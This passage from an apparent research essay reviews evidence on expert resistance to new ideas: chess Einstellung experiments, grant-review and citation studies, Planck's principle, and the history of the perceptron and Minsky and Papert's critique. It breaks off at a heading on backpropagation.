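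Bilalić and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-stage model in which memory proposes a move and the player then searches briefly for a better one. Stronger players do better at both stages because they have stored more patterns in finer detail, including rare ones. In the second experiment, the top group saw the best move immediately half the time, compared with 9% for Candidate Masters. In three of the four positions, some members of each group missed it at first. The top group later found it in 11 of 12 such cases, Masters in 13 of 24, and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. The weaker players searched for longer, with a median of at least 20 seconds for Candidate Masters and under 10 for the top group, so a lack of effort does not explain the difference.

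The difficulty of the better solution also mattered. On an easier fifth position, every expert found the best move, while most average players settled for the familiar one or failed in some other way. Experts seem prone to miss a better idea when it lies near the limit of what they know.

The team's third experiment is closer to the situation of a sceptic judging a method that has failed before. It used twelve specialists in one line of play and three positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, the plan failed because a bishop stood on a different square, and all twelve recognised that it failed. In the third, the bishop was still on the bad square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven other players did. Most of those seven considered it and rejected it, apparently because the feature that had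 ruined it was still there. The grandmasters also had doubts about it, but they liked the alternatives no better, so they examined it again.

A researcher who remembers why a method failed can make the same mistake. Her objection, for instance that the method needs far more data than its rivals, may still be true but no longer decisive because data have become easy to obtain. The grandmasters' example suggests that someone who deeply understands the old failure is the best person to notice this, provided she takes a second look.

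Experts also drop a familiar idea more easily when it is plainly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. In one position, a familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three other positions, the familiar-looking move was a blunder, and no experts and a minority of novices chose it. The experts who found the best move in the first position gradually looked away from the familiar one, while those who chose the familiar move kept looking at it.

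Experts probably have to see the flaw in a familiar method before they look for a better one. In one of the chess positions that Bilalić and colleagues used, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and most Candidate Masters still missed the best move. By analogy, researchers may be more likely to overlook a better method when the established one still produces respectable results than when it has obviously stopped working.

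### When knowledge points the wrong way

In some experiments, people who know less do better. In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) used the remote associates task, a word puzzle in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". A baseball fan is likely to think first of "home", which makes "home plate" and "broken home" but doesn't go with "shot". On misleading items like this one, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little.

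Bilalić and colleagues object that expertise in baseball is not expertise in word puzzles. They raise the same objection to a 1995 study by Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt, in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. The study was once a popular example of expertise impairing performance, but it is now weak evidence, partly because a better-controlled replication in 1997 found that people with experience of handling liquids did better.

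The objection about domains is less persuasive when applied to how experts respond to a new paradigm. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. The experts had more trouble than the novices with deep changes to the structure of the game. Bilalić and colleagues reply that bridge with new rules is a new game, at which nobody is yet an expert. But a new paradigm can also resemble a new game, in which skills from the old one apply only in part. A linguist who had spent years writing grammar rules was in a similar position when neural networks began to process language. Still, the bridge experts lost only part of their advantage and outplayed the novices under the new rules, so it would have been wrong to prefer a novice's judgement to theirs.

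Working with someone else may help. Wiley and Jolly (2003), in *When two heads are better than one expert*, had high-knowledge participants solve the word puzzles with a partner and reported a case in which pairs did better than individuals. Researchers already work together to some extent, so a laboratory study of people working alone may exaggerate how long a mistaken first idea would survive in a field where colleagues criticise each other's work.

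### Feeling like an expert

Other experiments concern what people believe they know, rather than what they actually know. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied overclaiming, which is claiming familiarity with things that do not exist. In one study, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit".

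People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The link was specific to a subject, so people who rated themselves highly in biology overclaimed about biology. It persisted when the researchers warned participants that some of the terms were fictitious, which suggests that people were not simply trying to impress.

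A correlation of this kind could arise because some people overrate themselves on everything. To address that possibility, the last study changed participants' sense of their own expertise by giving them either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), boosting people's self-perceived expertise led them to claim familiarity with places that do not exist.

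Overclaiming could contribute to lock-in if experts assume they already understand a new method and so never look into it. A researcher might have heard "neural network" in 2012, remembered the networks from her student days and thought there was nothing new to learn. But Atir and colleagues did not test whether overclaimers reject new ideas or refuse to learn about them. Overclaiming could just as well produce hype, since an enthusiast who feels like an expert may claim to understand a system that nobody understands yet.

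Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, measured openness more directly. They proposed that society allows experts to be more dogmatic than other people, so people who are made to feel expert will feel entitled to be closed-minded. They called this "earned dogmatism" and reported support for it in six experiments. In some of these, people took an easy or a difficult test of political knowledge and then rated how open they were to other political views. Those who took the easy test, which led them to feel knowledgeable, rated themselves as less open.

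Later work has weakened this result. In 2018, Robert Calin-Jageman published direct replications in which the effect appeared with only some of the ways of making people feel expert. If feeling expert were enough to cause closed-mindedness, every procedure that reliably produced the feeling should have worked. The effect may instead have come from something particular to the procedures that worked, such as what they implied about how an expert ought to behave.

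The measure is also weak for present purposes. In a public question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series*, the researchers, posting as Open-Minded_Experts, explained that they had used a self-report because it responded to small, short-term manipulations. They had not measured whether people would seek out other information. Saying "I am entitled to ignore other views" after a five-minute quiz is very different from ignoring a new research method for ten years. The experiments also manipulated a feeling of expertise in members of the public, whereas a scientist's confidence usually rests on years of real success. Earned dogmatism may exist, but the evidence is too thin to justify discounting someone's doubts because she is an expert.

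### How experts score research proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading medical research university to study experts doing a familiar part of their job. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which gave 2,130 scores.

The team measured a proposal's novelty separately from its distance from an evaluator's own work, which discussions of expert resistance often conflate. Novelty depended on how many pairs of the proposal's medical keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. Distance depended on how little its keywords overlapped with those of the evaluator's publications. A proposal can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other, as when a highly novel proposal is close to an evaluator's field.

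Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Because they were randomly assigned to proposals, and evaluators at different distances scored the same proposal, differences in proposal quality could not have produced the result. This is strong evidence that closeness to a proposal's subject caused the lower scores. The researchers found that the pattern did not fit an explanation based on evaluators' private interests, such as holding back competitors. They favour the view that people judge new ideas with limited information and attention. A specialist may notice more weaknesses in work she knows well, while an outsider gives it the benefit of the doubt.

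Akerlof and Michaillat's assumption that evaluators prefer candidates from their own side could still be true where researchers have divided into camps, although this result seems to conflict with it. The keywords record the subject someone works on, not the paradigm she supports, and two specialists in the same disease may belong to opposing schools. The experiment does show that we can't assume people favour a subject because they work close to it. In AI, someone who builds large language models may judge a proposal to improve them more harshly than a colleague in robotics would.

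Highly novel proposals also received lower scores. In an earlier working paper on the same competition, the team estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. That drop would not change the outcome for most proposals, but it could for one near the funding cut-off.

The evidence about novelty is weaker than the evidence about distance, because applicants chose what to propose and the researchers could not assign novelty at random. The most novel proposals may also have been less careful or less likely to work. The researchers used several statistical controls for quality, and attributed only a minority of the penalty to doubts about feasibility. Even so, the lower scores were a mistake only if the novel proposals were as worth funding as the others, which can't be determined from the scores alone. If most highly novel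 proposals fail, the penalty might be too small.

### From puzzles to research programmes

These experiments clearly demonstrate error only where the experimenter knows the right answer. For example, a chess position has a shortest win, and "pre-rated stocks" do not exist. When researchers judge a new AI method, nobody knows the right answer, and the person who stays with the old method may be correct. The grant experiment is much closer to that situation, so it cannot show who was mistaken.

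The effect could be weaker or stronger in research because researchers have more time. The chess players had minutes to escape a misleading first idea, whereas a researcher has years, along with colleagues who want to prove her wrong. But over those years she may also build a career on the idea, train students in it and apply for money to study it. The chess players had no such stake in the smothered mate, so the experiments don't measure the effect of these commitments. Based on Akerlof and Michaillat's model, they may matter more than any limit on attention. Bilalić and colleagues think the mechanism they found in chess may also explain why scientists discount evidence against their theories. They mention that experts reading chest X-rays tend to miss further abnormalities after finding one, but they leave it to future work to establish whether the same mechanism is responsible.

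The encouraging result about grandmasters also may not apply to AI researchers. A grandmaster has played thousands of games and quickly learned the outcome of each, whereas an AI researcher may live through only one or two changes of paradigm and wait a decade to learn who was right. Practice can teach her a lot about how particular methods fail, but it gives her few chances to learn how often a failed method later succeeds. Her technical objections therefore deserve more weight than her prediction of whether a rival approach will succeed. If she says that a method failed for lack of data, a forecaster can check whether the data now exist and whether anyone has tried again.

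## Studies of how scientific communities accept new theories

Max Planck argued that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up knowing it from the start, not because experts abandon ideas they have defended for decades. The economist Paul Samuelson gave this idea its popular form, that science progresses one funeral at a time, and sociologists now call it Planck's principle.

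Planck had in mind the reception of his 1879 doctoral thesis on the second law of thermodynamics, which he complained had no effect on other physicists. According to *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a botanical review, Gustav Kirchhoff rejected the thesis, and Planck believed that Hermann von Helmholtz had not even read it. Yet the episode fits the principle badly, as Peter Messeri pointed out in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988). Physicists seem to have accepted Planck's results little more than ten years after his first rebuffs. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win physicists over, was fourteen years older.

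The principle combines three claims that could be true or false separately: older scientists are slower to accept new theories, scientists of any age rarely change their minds, and a field cannot move on until its leaders are gone. If older scientists are slower but still convert within a few years, a new theory can become accepted while they are still alive.

### Age and acceptance

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim about age in *Planck's Principle* (1978), using British scientists' responses to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869, according to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities. Most accepted evolution by 1869, and their age in 1859 did not predict how quickly they did so. The minority who still had not accepted it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than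 those who had.

Age did affect who resisted longest, but summaries of the study often omit this second result and report that age made no difference. Those holdouts may well have died unconvinced, as Planck would have expected, but they were few, and most of their colleagues had already changed their minds.

Diamond (1980) found a similarly weak effect of age in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*. Many traditional economic historians disliked cliometrics, which uses economic theory and statistics to study history. A scholar's year of birth explained less than 10% of the variance in acceptance. Guessing each scholar's position from age would therefore produce errors only about 5% smaller than guessing the average for everybody.

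The acceptance of plate tectonics fits Planck's claim less well, because the first geologists to accept it were older. For most of the twentieth century, geologists believed that continents do not move. Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists and recorded when each began to work on the assumption that continents move. Those who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years older, counting from the start of their careers, than those who had not. Those who switched in 1964 were 23 years older than colleagues who had not yet switched. After strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, the gap narrowed and then reversed, with younger scientists switching sooner.

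Messeri attributes this pattern to professional risk. While most of a field regards a theory as heresy, supporting it can damage a career, and senior scientists with secure posts and reputations are best able to withstand the damage. Once the theory is respectable, supporting it carries little risk, and younger scientists become more likely to accept it because they have less invested in the old theory. He found the same sequence in H. Gilman McCann's data on Lavoisier's chemistry. The earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists became more likely to convert only after 1785, when the new chemistry was already gaining acceptance.

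The account also fits Abraham Loeb's complaint that young astrophysicists repeat the views of the people who may hire them. Messeri could see only what the young geologists published, not what they privately believed. Some may have accepted in 1963 that continents move but thought it wiser to write about something else. Very few scientists of any age switched that early, so the averages of 19 and 23 years are based on only a few people.

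Diamond later used the case of polywater to estimate the cost of supporting the wrong theory. Polywater was a supposed new form of water that chemists studied eagerly in the late 1960s, and it turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Scientists who had written about it received fewer citations afterwards than those who had not, even if they had written against it. Diamond valued the lost citations at roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. The scientists who had written about polywater were no more likely to leave university employment, so the penalty was modest. If even critics of a failed idea lose citations, many scientists will sensibly ignore a new idea until someone else has tested it.

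According to the physicist James Trefil, geologists abandoned the idea of fixed continents in less than five years once the data came in. That was far too quickly for a new generation to have replaced the old one. He also notes that the theory they accepted, plate tectonics, differed from the one their predecessors had rejected, Alfred Wegener's continental drift. Wegener's theory wrongly implied that the average height of the continents would increase over time, and it lacked a workable mechanism for moving them, which plate tectonics supplied. The geologists of the 1920s had correctly identified much of what was wrong with Wegener's theory, although they were mistaken in thinking that continents don't move.

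Age seems to matter more to what scientists put into their own papers than to which theories they accept. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education describes research finding that younger scientists were more willing to try new ideas in their work. Other researchers, whose study appears in Nautilus' *Is this why science advances one funeral at a time*, contend that ageing scientists grow attached to the ideas on which they built their careers, but also become better at connecting established ideas. These findings are compatible with those on Darwin and plate tectonics, because a scientist can accept a theory without building her next project on it. A review of the quantitative studies, cited in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, described the evidence for Planck's principle as "generally mixed".

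### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

Most of these studies examine who accepts a theory, but *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines whether a leading scientist's presence affects what other scientists work on.

The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still active in research, at a median age of 61. Deaths are useful here because they are much less likely than voluntary departures to depend on a subject's prospects. Scientists who choose to leave a subject may do so because it is running out of good problems. Sudden deaths, which made up 41% of the total, are especially unlikely to depend on the subject's prospects. The results held for both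 sudden and expected deaths.

For each paper on which the star was the senior author in her last five years, the researchers defined a subfield as the papers closest to it in subject, using the keywords and text in PubMed, a database of medical research. They did not use data on who cites or works with whom, so the definition does not depend on social ties. They found 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who were still alive, matching them on the journal and year of the original paper, its number of authors, its citations and the star's age. Before the deaths, subfields in the two groups were about the same size and were growing and shrinking at about the same rate.

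The comparison is a difference-in-differences, which means that the researchers measured how much each group changed and then compared the changes. In simplified form:

effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star died) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star lived) − 1

In an invented example, annual output falls from 100 papers to 88 in subfields that lost a star and from 100 to 81 in the others. The effect is a relative increase of 0.88 ÷ 0.81 − 1, or about 8.6%, even though both groups shrank. The actual analysis also adjusted for the calendar year, the age of each subfield and its fixed characteristics.

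After a star's death, papers by scientists who had never collaborated with her rose by 8.6% relative to the comparison group. The standard error implies a range of roughly 3% to 15%. Papers by her former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Both changes began only after the death and grew over time. Collaborators had produced only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose slightly, by 5%, though that estimate is uncertain. Activity in both groups was declining by then, so "rose" means only relative to the comparison group.

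The additional papers were unusually influential. The table shows the researchers' estimates for non-collaborators, converted to percentages, and groups papers by how often others eventually cited them compared with all papers from the same year.

| Eventual citation rank | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
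| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Citations measure attention more than truth, but an influx of weak papers by opportunists would have produced the opposite pattern.

After a star died, most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's rivals within it, as Azoulay and colleagues had expected. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on research from elsewhere. Only papers that cited nothing from within the subfield increased, by about 14%. The newcomers did not overturn what the star had established, and their papers were not especially disruptive on a measure of how far new work displaces the work it builds on. In Kuhn's terms, this was change within normal science, with the existing paradigm left in place.

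### Why outsiders stayed away

Few of these scientists were in a position to block outsiders by rejecting their grant applications and papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels at the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The researchers concluded that the prospect of challenging a leading figure deterred outsiders.

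Differences between star scientists support the idea that outsiders stay away from a star's field out of fear. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with 4% for the rest. Dividing the stars by research funding instead gave figures of 18% for the better funded and 1% for the rest. These are correlations, because eminence was not assigned at random. Outsiders may also stay away for a reason other than fear, because an eminent scientist with a large laboratory may get to the best problems first, leaving them little to gain by competing while she is alive.

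The star's collaborators may still matter through their control of funding. Among the more highly cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, but did not detectably rise where more had. Entry also tended to be weaker in close-knit subfields, though those differences were not statistically significant.

Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and for older stars it was small and uncertain. If Planck were right that new theories gain acceptance when stubborn old scientists die, the deaths of the oldest stars should have opened up their fields the most. Perhaps the older stars had already lost much of their influence.

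It is also unclear whether science would gain if stars left sooner. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in a working paper first issued in 2015 that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but added that stars are very unlikely to harm science overall. They drew no policy conclusions in the published version, partly because protecting a young field from outsiders may help it build shared methods, and the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

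### Slow recognition and crowded fields

A new idea can also be slow to gain recognition when no eminent scientist opposes it. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research articles from 2001 across all the sciences. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations that were harder to make. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the 1% most cited, but less likely to be among them in the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected.

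A lack of early citations is therefore weak evidence against a highly novel approach. This does not imply that neglected novel papers are usually good, since the higher variance in impact means that novelty raised the risk of little impact as well as the chance of a large one.

Journal reviewers may not be to blame for the delay. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers did not substantially disfavour novel papers and that editors, particularly at *Cell*, preferred them. Funding competitions do tend to select against novelty, as in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues. The difference may arise because a finished paper includes results, whereas reviewers of a proposal must judge a method that has none yet.

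The number of papers in a field may also hinder the acceptance of new theories. Johan Chu and James Evans, in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers per year, a larger share of citations went to already well-cited papers, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less. New papers became less likely to reach that list or to disrupt existing work. The few that reached it tended to do so abruptly rather than gradually.

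Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers rely on well-known work, and that when many new ideas compete at once, none gains a following. If so, a community could keep using an approach even if every member would welcome a better one. But a stable list of most-cited papers might also mean that a field has found methods that work, and citation counts cannot show which explanation is right. Large fields also differ from small ones in other ways, including age, so size may not be the reason the list is stable.

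### Changing minds without changing fields

The geologists who converted within five years and the biologists who kept out of a star's subfield may have weighed their risks in much the same way. By 1967, the evidence that continents move was strong enough that a geologist risked little by accepting it and a good deal by denying it. A biologist with an unconventional idea about a star's subject had no such evidence to protect her, and could work on something else. Azoulay and colleagues note that studies have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories, and suggest that scientists lose too much by resisting such theories. Status and alliances can matter more in ordinary research, where no result is decisive.

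This weakens Akerlof and Michaillat's model, which assumed that scientists never change paradigms, because the geologists did. But it supports the concern behind the model. A field whose members would all accept good evidence can still be slow to get it if few people are willing to do the work to produce it, as happened with Zollman's simulated scientists. When experts dismiss a new method, a forecaster should therefore ask whether anyone has tested it properly, as well as whether the experts would believe the result.

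### Theories that lost

The studies of Darwin, cliometrics and plate tectonics have the same selection bias as histories of AI methods, because all three cover ideas that were eventually accepted. Resistance that looks stubborn in these cases would have looked like good judgement in the case of polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water containing impurities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that younger scientists accept 80% of the new theories that eventually succeed and 40% of those that fail, while older scientists accept 60% and 15%. A historian who studied only successful theories would conclude that age makes scientists resistant to new ideas. The older scientists in this example are more cautious, but their acceptance is better evidence that a theory will succeed, with a likelihood ratio of 4 compared with 2 for younger scientists. If a theory initially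 had a 20% chance of success, acceptance by a younger scientist would raise that to 33%, and acceptance by an older one would raise it to 50%. Nobody seems to have measured acceptance by age for a good sample of failed theories, so we do not know whether real scientists resemble this example.

The sample could also make science look healthier than it is, because the evidence that communities switch quickly comes from communities that did switch. If a field resisted a correct theory and never came to accept it, historians would have no famous conversion to study.

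Azoulay and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they chose their subfields without regard to which ideas later succeeded. But their result covers only the academic life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields, and they warn against applying it elsewhere. Where research needs expensive equipment, they expect insiders to inherit control of it. They found effects of similar size in subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which also need a large organisation, but had too few cases to be sure. They also leave open whether the findings apply to industry, where market signals influence what people work on.

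Both doubts apply to AI. Training the largest models takes enormous computing power, so the people who allocate it may have more influence than the most eminent researchers, which could narrow AI research to a few methods. But companies have reason to adopt a method that works even if famous researchers dislike it. The pace is also different, since GPT-3 came only three years after the transformer, far too soon for researchers' deaths to have decided the outcome. Researchers must have changed their minds, as Christopher Potts did, or newcomers must have outnumbered them.

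Messeri's account of risk probably applies better to AI, since junior researchers everywhere need jobs. If so, the first public dissent from a dominant approach will often come from people with secure reputations. Yann LeCun's reputation helps explain why he can risk calling large language models a dead end, but it is weak evidence of whether he is right, because a senior scientist can also risk backing a theory that fails.

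## Histories of two AI approaches that experts wrongly dismissed

Studies of citations and careers can show that scientists were slow to adopt an idea, but they rarely record what the doubters knew or how they reasoned. Such records exist for neural networks and statistical language processing. In both cases, experts raised largely correct objections, which they or their readers then applied to methods for which the objections did not hold. Both approaches later succeeded, so the two cases cannot show how often experts make this mistake.

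### The perceptron and its publicity

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. His paper *The Perceptron* (1958) presented it as a hypothetical nervous system, meant to explain how a brain might store information and use it to recognise things.

His first machine, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors. Fixed connections carried their signals to 512 association units, each of which received at most 40 of them, and adjustable connections led from these units to eight output units. An output unit multiplied each signal it received by a weight, added up the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training changed only these weights. If an output unit did not fire when it should have, the machine raised the weights on its active connections, and if it fired when it should not have, the machine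 lowered them.

Rosenblatt claimed that if some set of weights could classify all the examples correctly, this procedure would find such a set after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI who had been at school with Rosenblatt, did not believe the claim at first. He accepted it once it proved mathematically correct, and began to wonder what such a machine could not do.

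In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which funded him, presented the perceptron to the press. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the event and its consequences, partly from interviews with participants. A simulated perceptron classified squares as being on the left or right of a field and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

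The demonstration supported a much narrower claim. The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped on the retina, not by their shape. It could not have distinguished squares from triangles of similar size if the researchers had scattered them across the visual field.

Olazaran argues that Rosenblatt was open about the machine's limits in his technical work, contrary to popular histories, which often say that Rosenblatt's exaggerations provoked a justified reaction. Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of connections and how to separate a figure from its background. In it, he also complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

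But some of the hype came from Rosenblatt himself, not from journalists. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) quotes a January 1957 report in which he wrote that devices like the perceptron should eventually form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence. In 1959 he called the perceptron the first machine capable of original ideas. He was candid with specialists but exaggerated elsewhere, and a critic who answered only the exaggerations would have missed the stronger part of his case.

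### What a single unit cannot compute

The best-known objection to the perceptron concerns exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Take a single unit with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, which fires when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > θ

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights and θ is the threshold. To compute exclusive-or, the unit would have to meet four conditions.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Should the unit fire? | Condition |
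|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | θ ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | *w*₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | *w*₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must exceed θ. The fourth condition requires the opposite, so no choice of weights and threshold will work, however long the training lasts.

Exclusive-or is one of many rules that a unit of this kind cannot follow. A unit with two inputs can follow 14 of the 16 possible rules for when to fire, but one with three inputs can follow only 104 of 256, and one with four only 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%.

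An extra layer of two "hidden" units between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. The first unit fires when *x*₁ + *x*₂ exceeds 0.5, and the second fires when the sum exceeds 1.5. The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and fires when the total exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs that are 1 | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Total at the output | Does the output fire? |
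|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Researchers knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or in a review to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks and pointed out that several layers could compute any such rule. But he wrote that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate units. In the example above, a person chose the weights by hand, which defeats the purpose of a machine that learns.

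### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert spent several years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working out the perceptron's limits and published the results in *Perceptrons* (1969). Papert later admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and to a worry that research on neural networks was wasting money and effort.

Minsky and Papert's theorems concern a perceptron whose association units each receive input from a limited part of the retina. They needed this kind of restriction because an association unit that received input from the whole retina and could compute any function of it would solve the problem by itself. They thought the perceptron was interesting only if it could reach a global judgement by adding up local evidence.

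Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity (whether the number of black points is odd or even) requires at least one association unit to receive connections from the entire retina. Exclusive-or is the smallest case, with a retina of two points.

Another concerns connectedness, or whether the black points form a single piece. To determine this, at least one association unit must receive input from a number of points that grows without limit as the retina grows. For a retina of 100 by 100 points, that number is many hundreds.

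A simpler version of the connectedness proof applies the exclusive-or argument to pictures. Each association unit receives input from only a small circle of the picture. The proof uses a long figure that is in one piece if exactly one of its ends has been altered and in two pieces otherwise. The ends are too far apart for any circle to include both. The original figure is in two pieces, so its weighted total must not exceed the threshold. Altering either end alone joins the pieces, so each change must add enough to push the total over the threshold. If both ends are altered, the total rises by both amounts, because no unit receives input from both ends. The perceptron then classifies the figure as one piece when it is in two.

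The proofs are still valid. In the 2011 interview *The problem with perceptrons*, Minsky complained of a "false rumor" that they did not apply to later networks. He had a point, because the theorem still limits how those networks can compute parity. The two-unit solution to exclusive-or extends to parity for any number of inputs, with one hidden unit per input and thresholds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, but each hidden unit must then receive every input, as the theorem requires. But a network can be very useful even if it can't count dots using only local evidence.

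David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, made a similar reply in 1970. He wrote that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns that were almost impossible to sort by eye into connected and unconnected. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so he was not troubled by a machine that shared its weaknesses. Block's reply is fair if the perceptron is judged as a model of the brain. It is a much weaker defence of the perceptron as the useful machine the Navy hoped for, because Minsky and Papert showed that an ordinary computer could answer both questions with a short program and very little memory.

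Minsky and Papert said far less about networks with several trainable layers. They reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about how such networks learn. Liu's notes on the mathematics of *Perceptrons* describe its last chapter as mostly interpretations and brief lessons drawn from the exact results. The opinion about multilayer networks was one of these, and the earlier theorems gave it little support.

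### How a conjecture came to count as proof

Many readers overlooked the distinction. According to 37steps, a website about pattern recognition, people who presented work on multilayer networks were asked for almost 25 years whether they had read Minsky and Papert. Engineers welcomed a reason to avoid perceptrons because they had other methods that were easier to train. Papert later wrote that people in AI had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

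In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters needed to establish their approach as the legitimate one. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported symbolic AI, and the leading symbolic AI centres controlled access to the best computers. Even before *Perceptrons*, a standard 1963 collection of AI papers left out neural networks because its editors found the field's progress "barely discernible".

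His account explains well why people treated an opinion as a theorem, but it is less good at explaining why researchers had stopped working on networks, since most of them stopped before the book appeared. Two of the three main American projects that Olazaran describes had ended or changed direction by about 1966.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Widrow reported some success with small ones in 1962 but never found a general training rule. Meanwhile, his method for training a single layer worked very well in adaptive antennas, and others soon used it to cancel echoes in telephone equipment. He told Olazaran that he switched mainly because he could not train the deeper networks. At the Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group hit the same obstacle as its funding ran out. The group hired one of Minsky's students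 to teach it the programming language of symbolic AI and built a mobile robot instead.

These researchers' testimony deserves more weight than Minsky's because they had good reason to want neural networks to succeed. When Olazaran interviewed several of them in 1989, most blamed the training problem, even though the field had revived and they might have been tempted to blame their opponents.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971, though he never obtained the large grants he wanted. The Office of Naval Research typically gave a project $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. But Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, doubted that more money would have achieved much at the time. Lack of money does not explain Widrow's departure either, since he found useful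 applications for his single-layer method and preferred to work on those.

Slow computers also explain only part of the delay. Training a network of 10,000 weights with 20 passes through 10,000 examples takes about 12 billion arithmetic operations, if each weight needs about six per example. The IBM 704 used in the 1958 demonstration, at some 12,000 additions a second, would have needed more than eleven days. The fastest machine of the mid-1960s, at a million operations a second, could have finished in under four hours. Few researchers could get that much time on such a machine, but training a modest network was possible for someone who knew how.

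The lack of a training method therefore seems to best explain why people left the field, and the standing of symbolic AI seems to best explain why so few came back. A forecast in 1969 that multilayer networks would achieve little of practical value within ten years would have been right. But the evidence did not justify extending that forecast indefinitely, because nobody had shown that the training problem was insoluble.

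### Backpropagation

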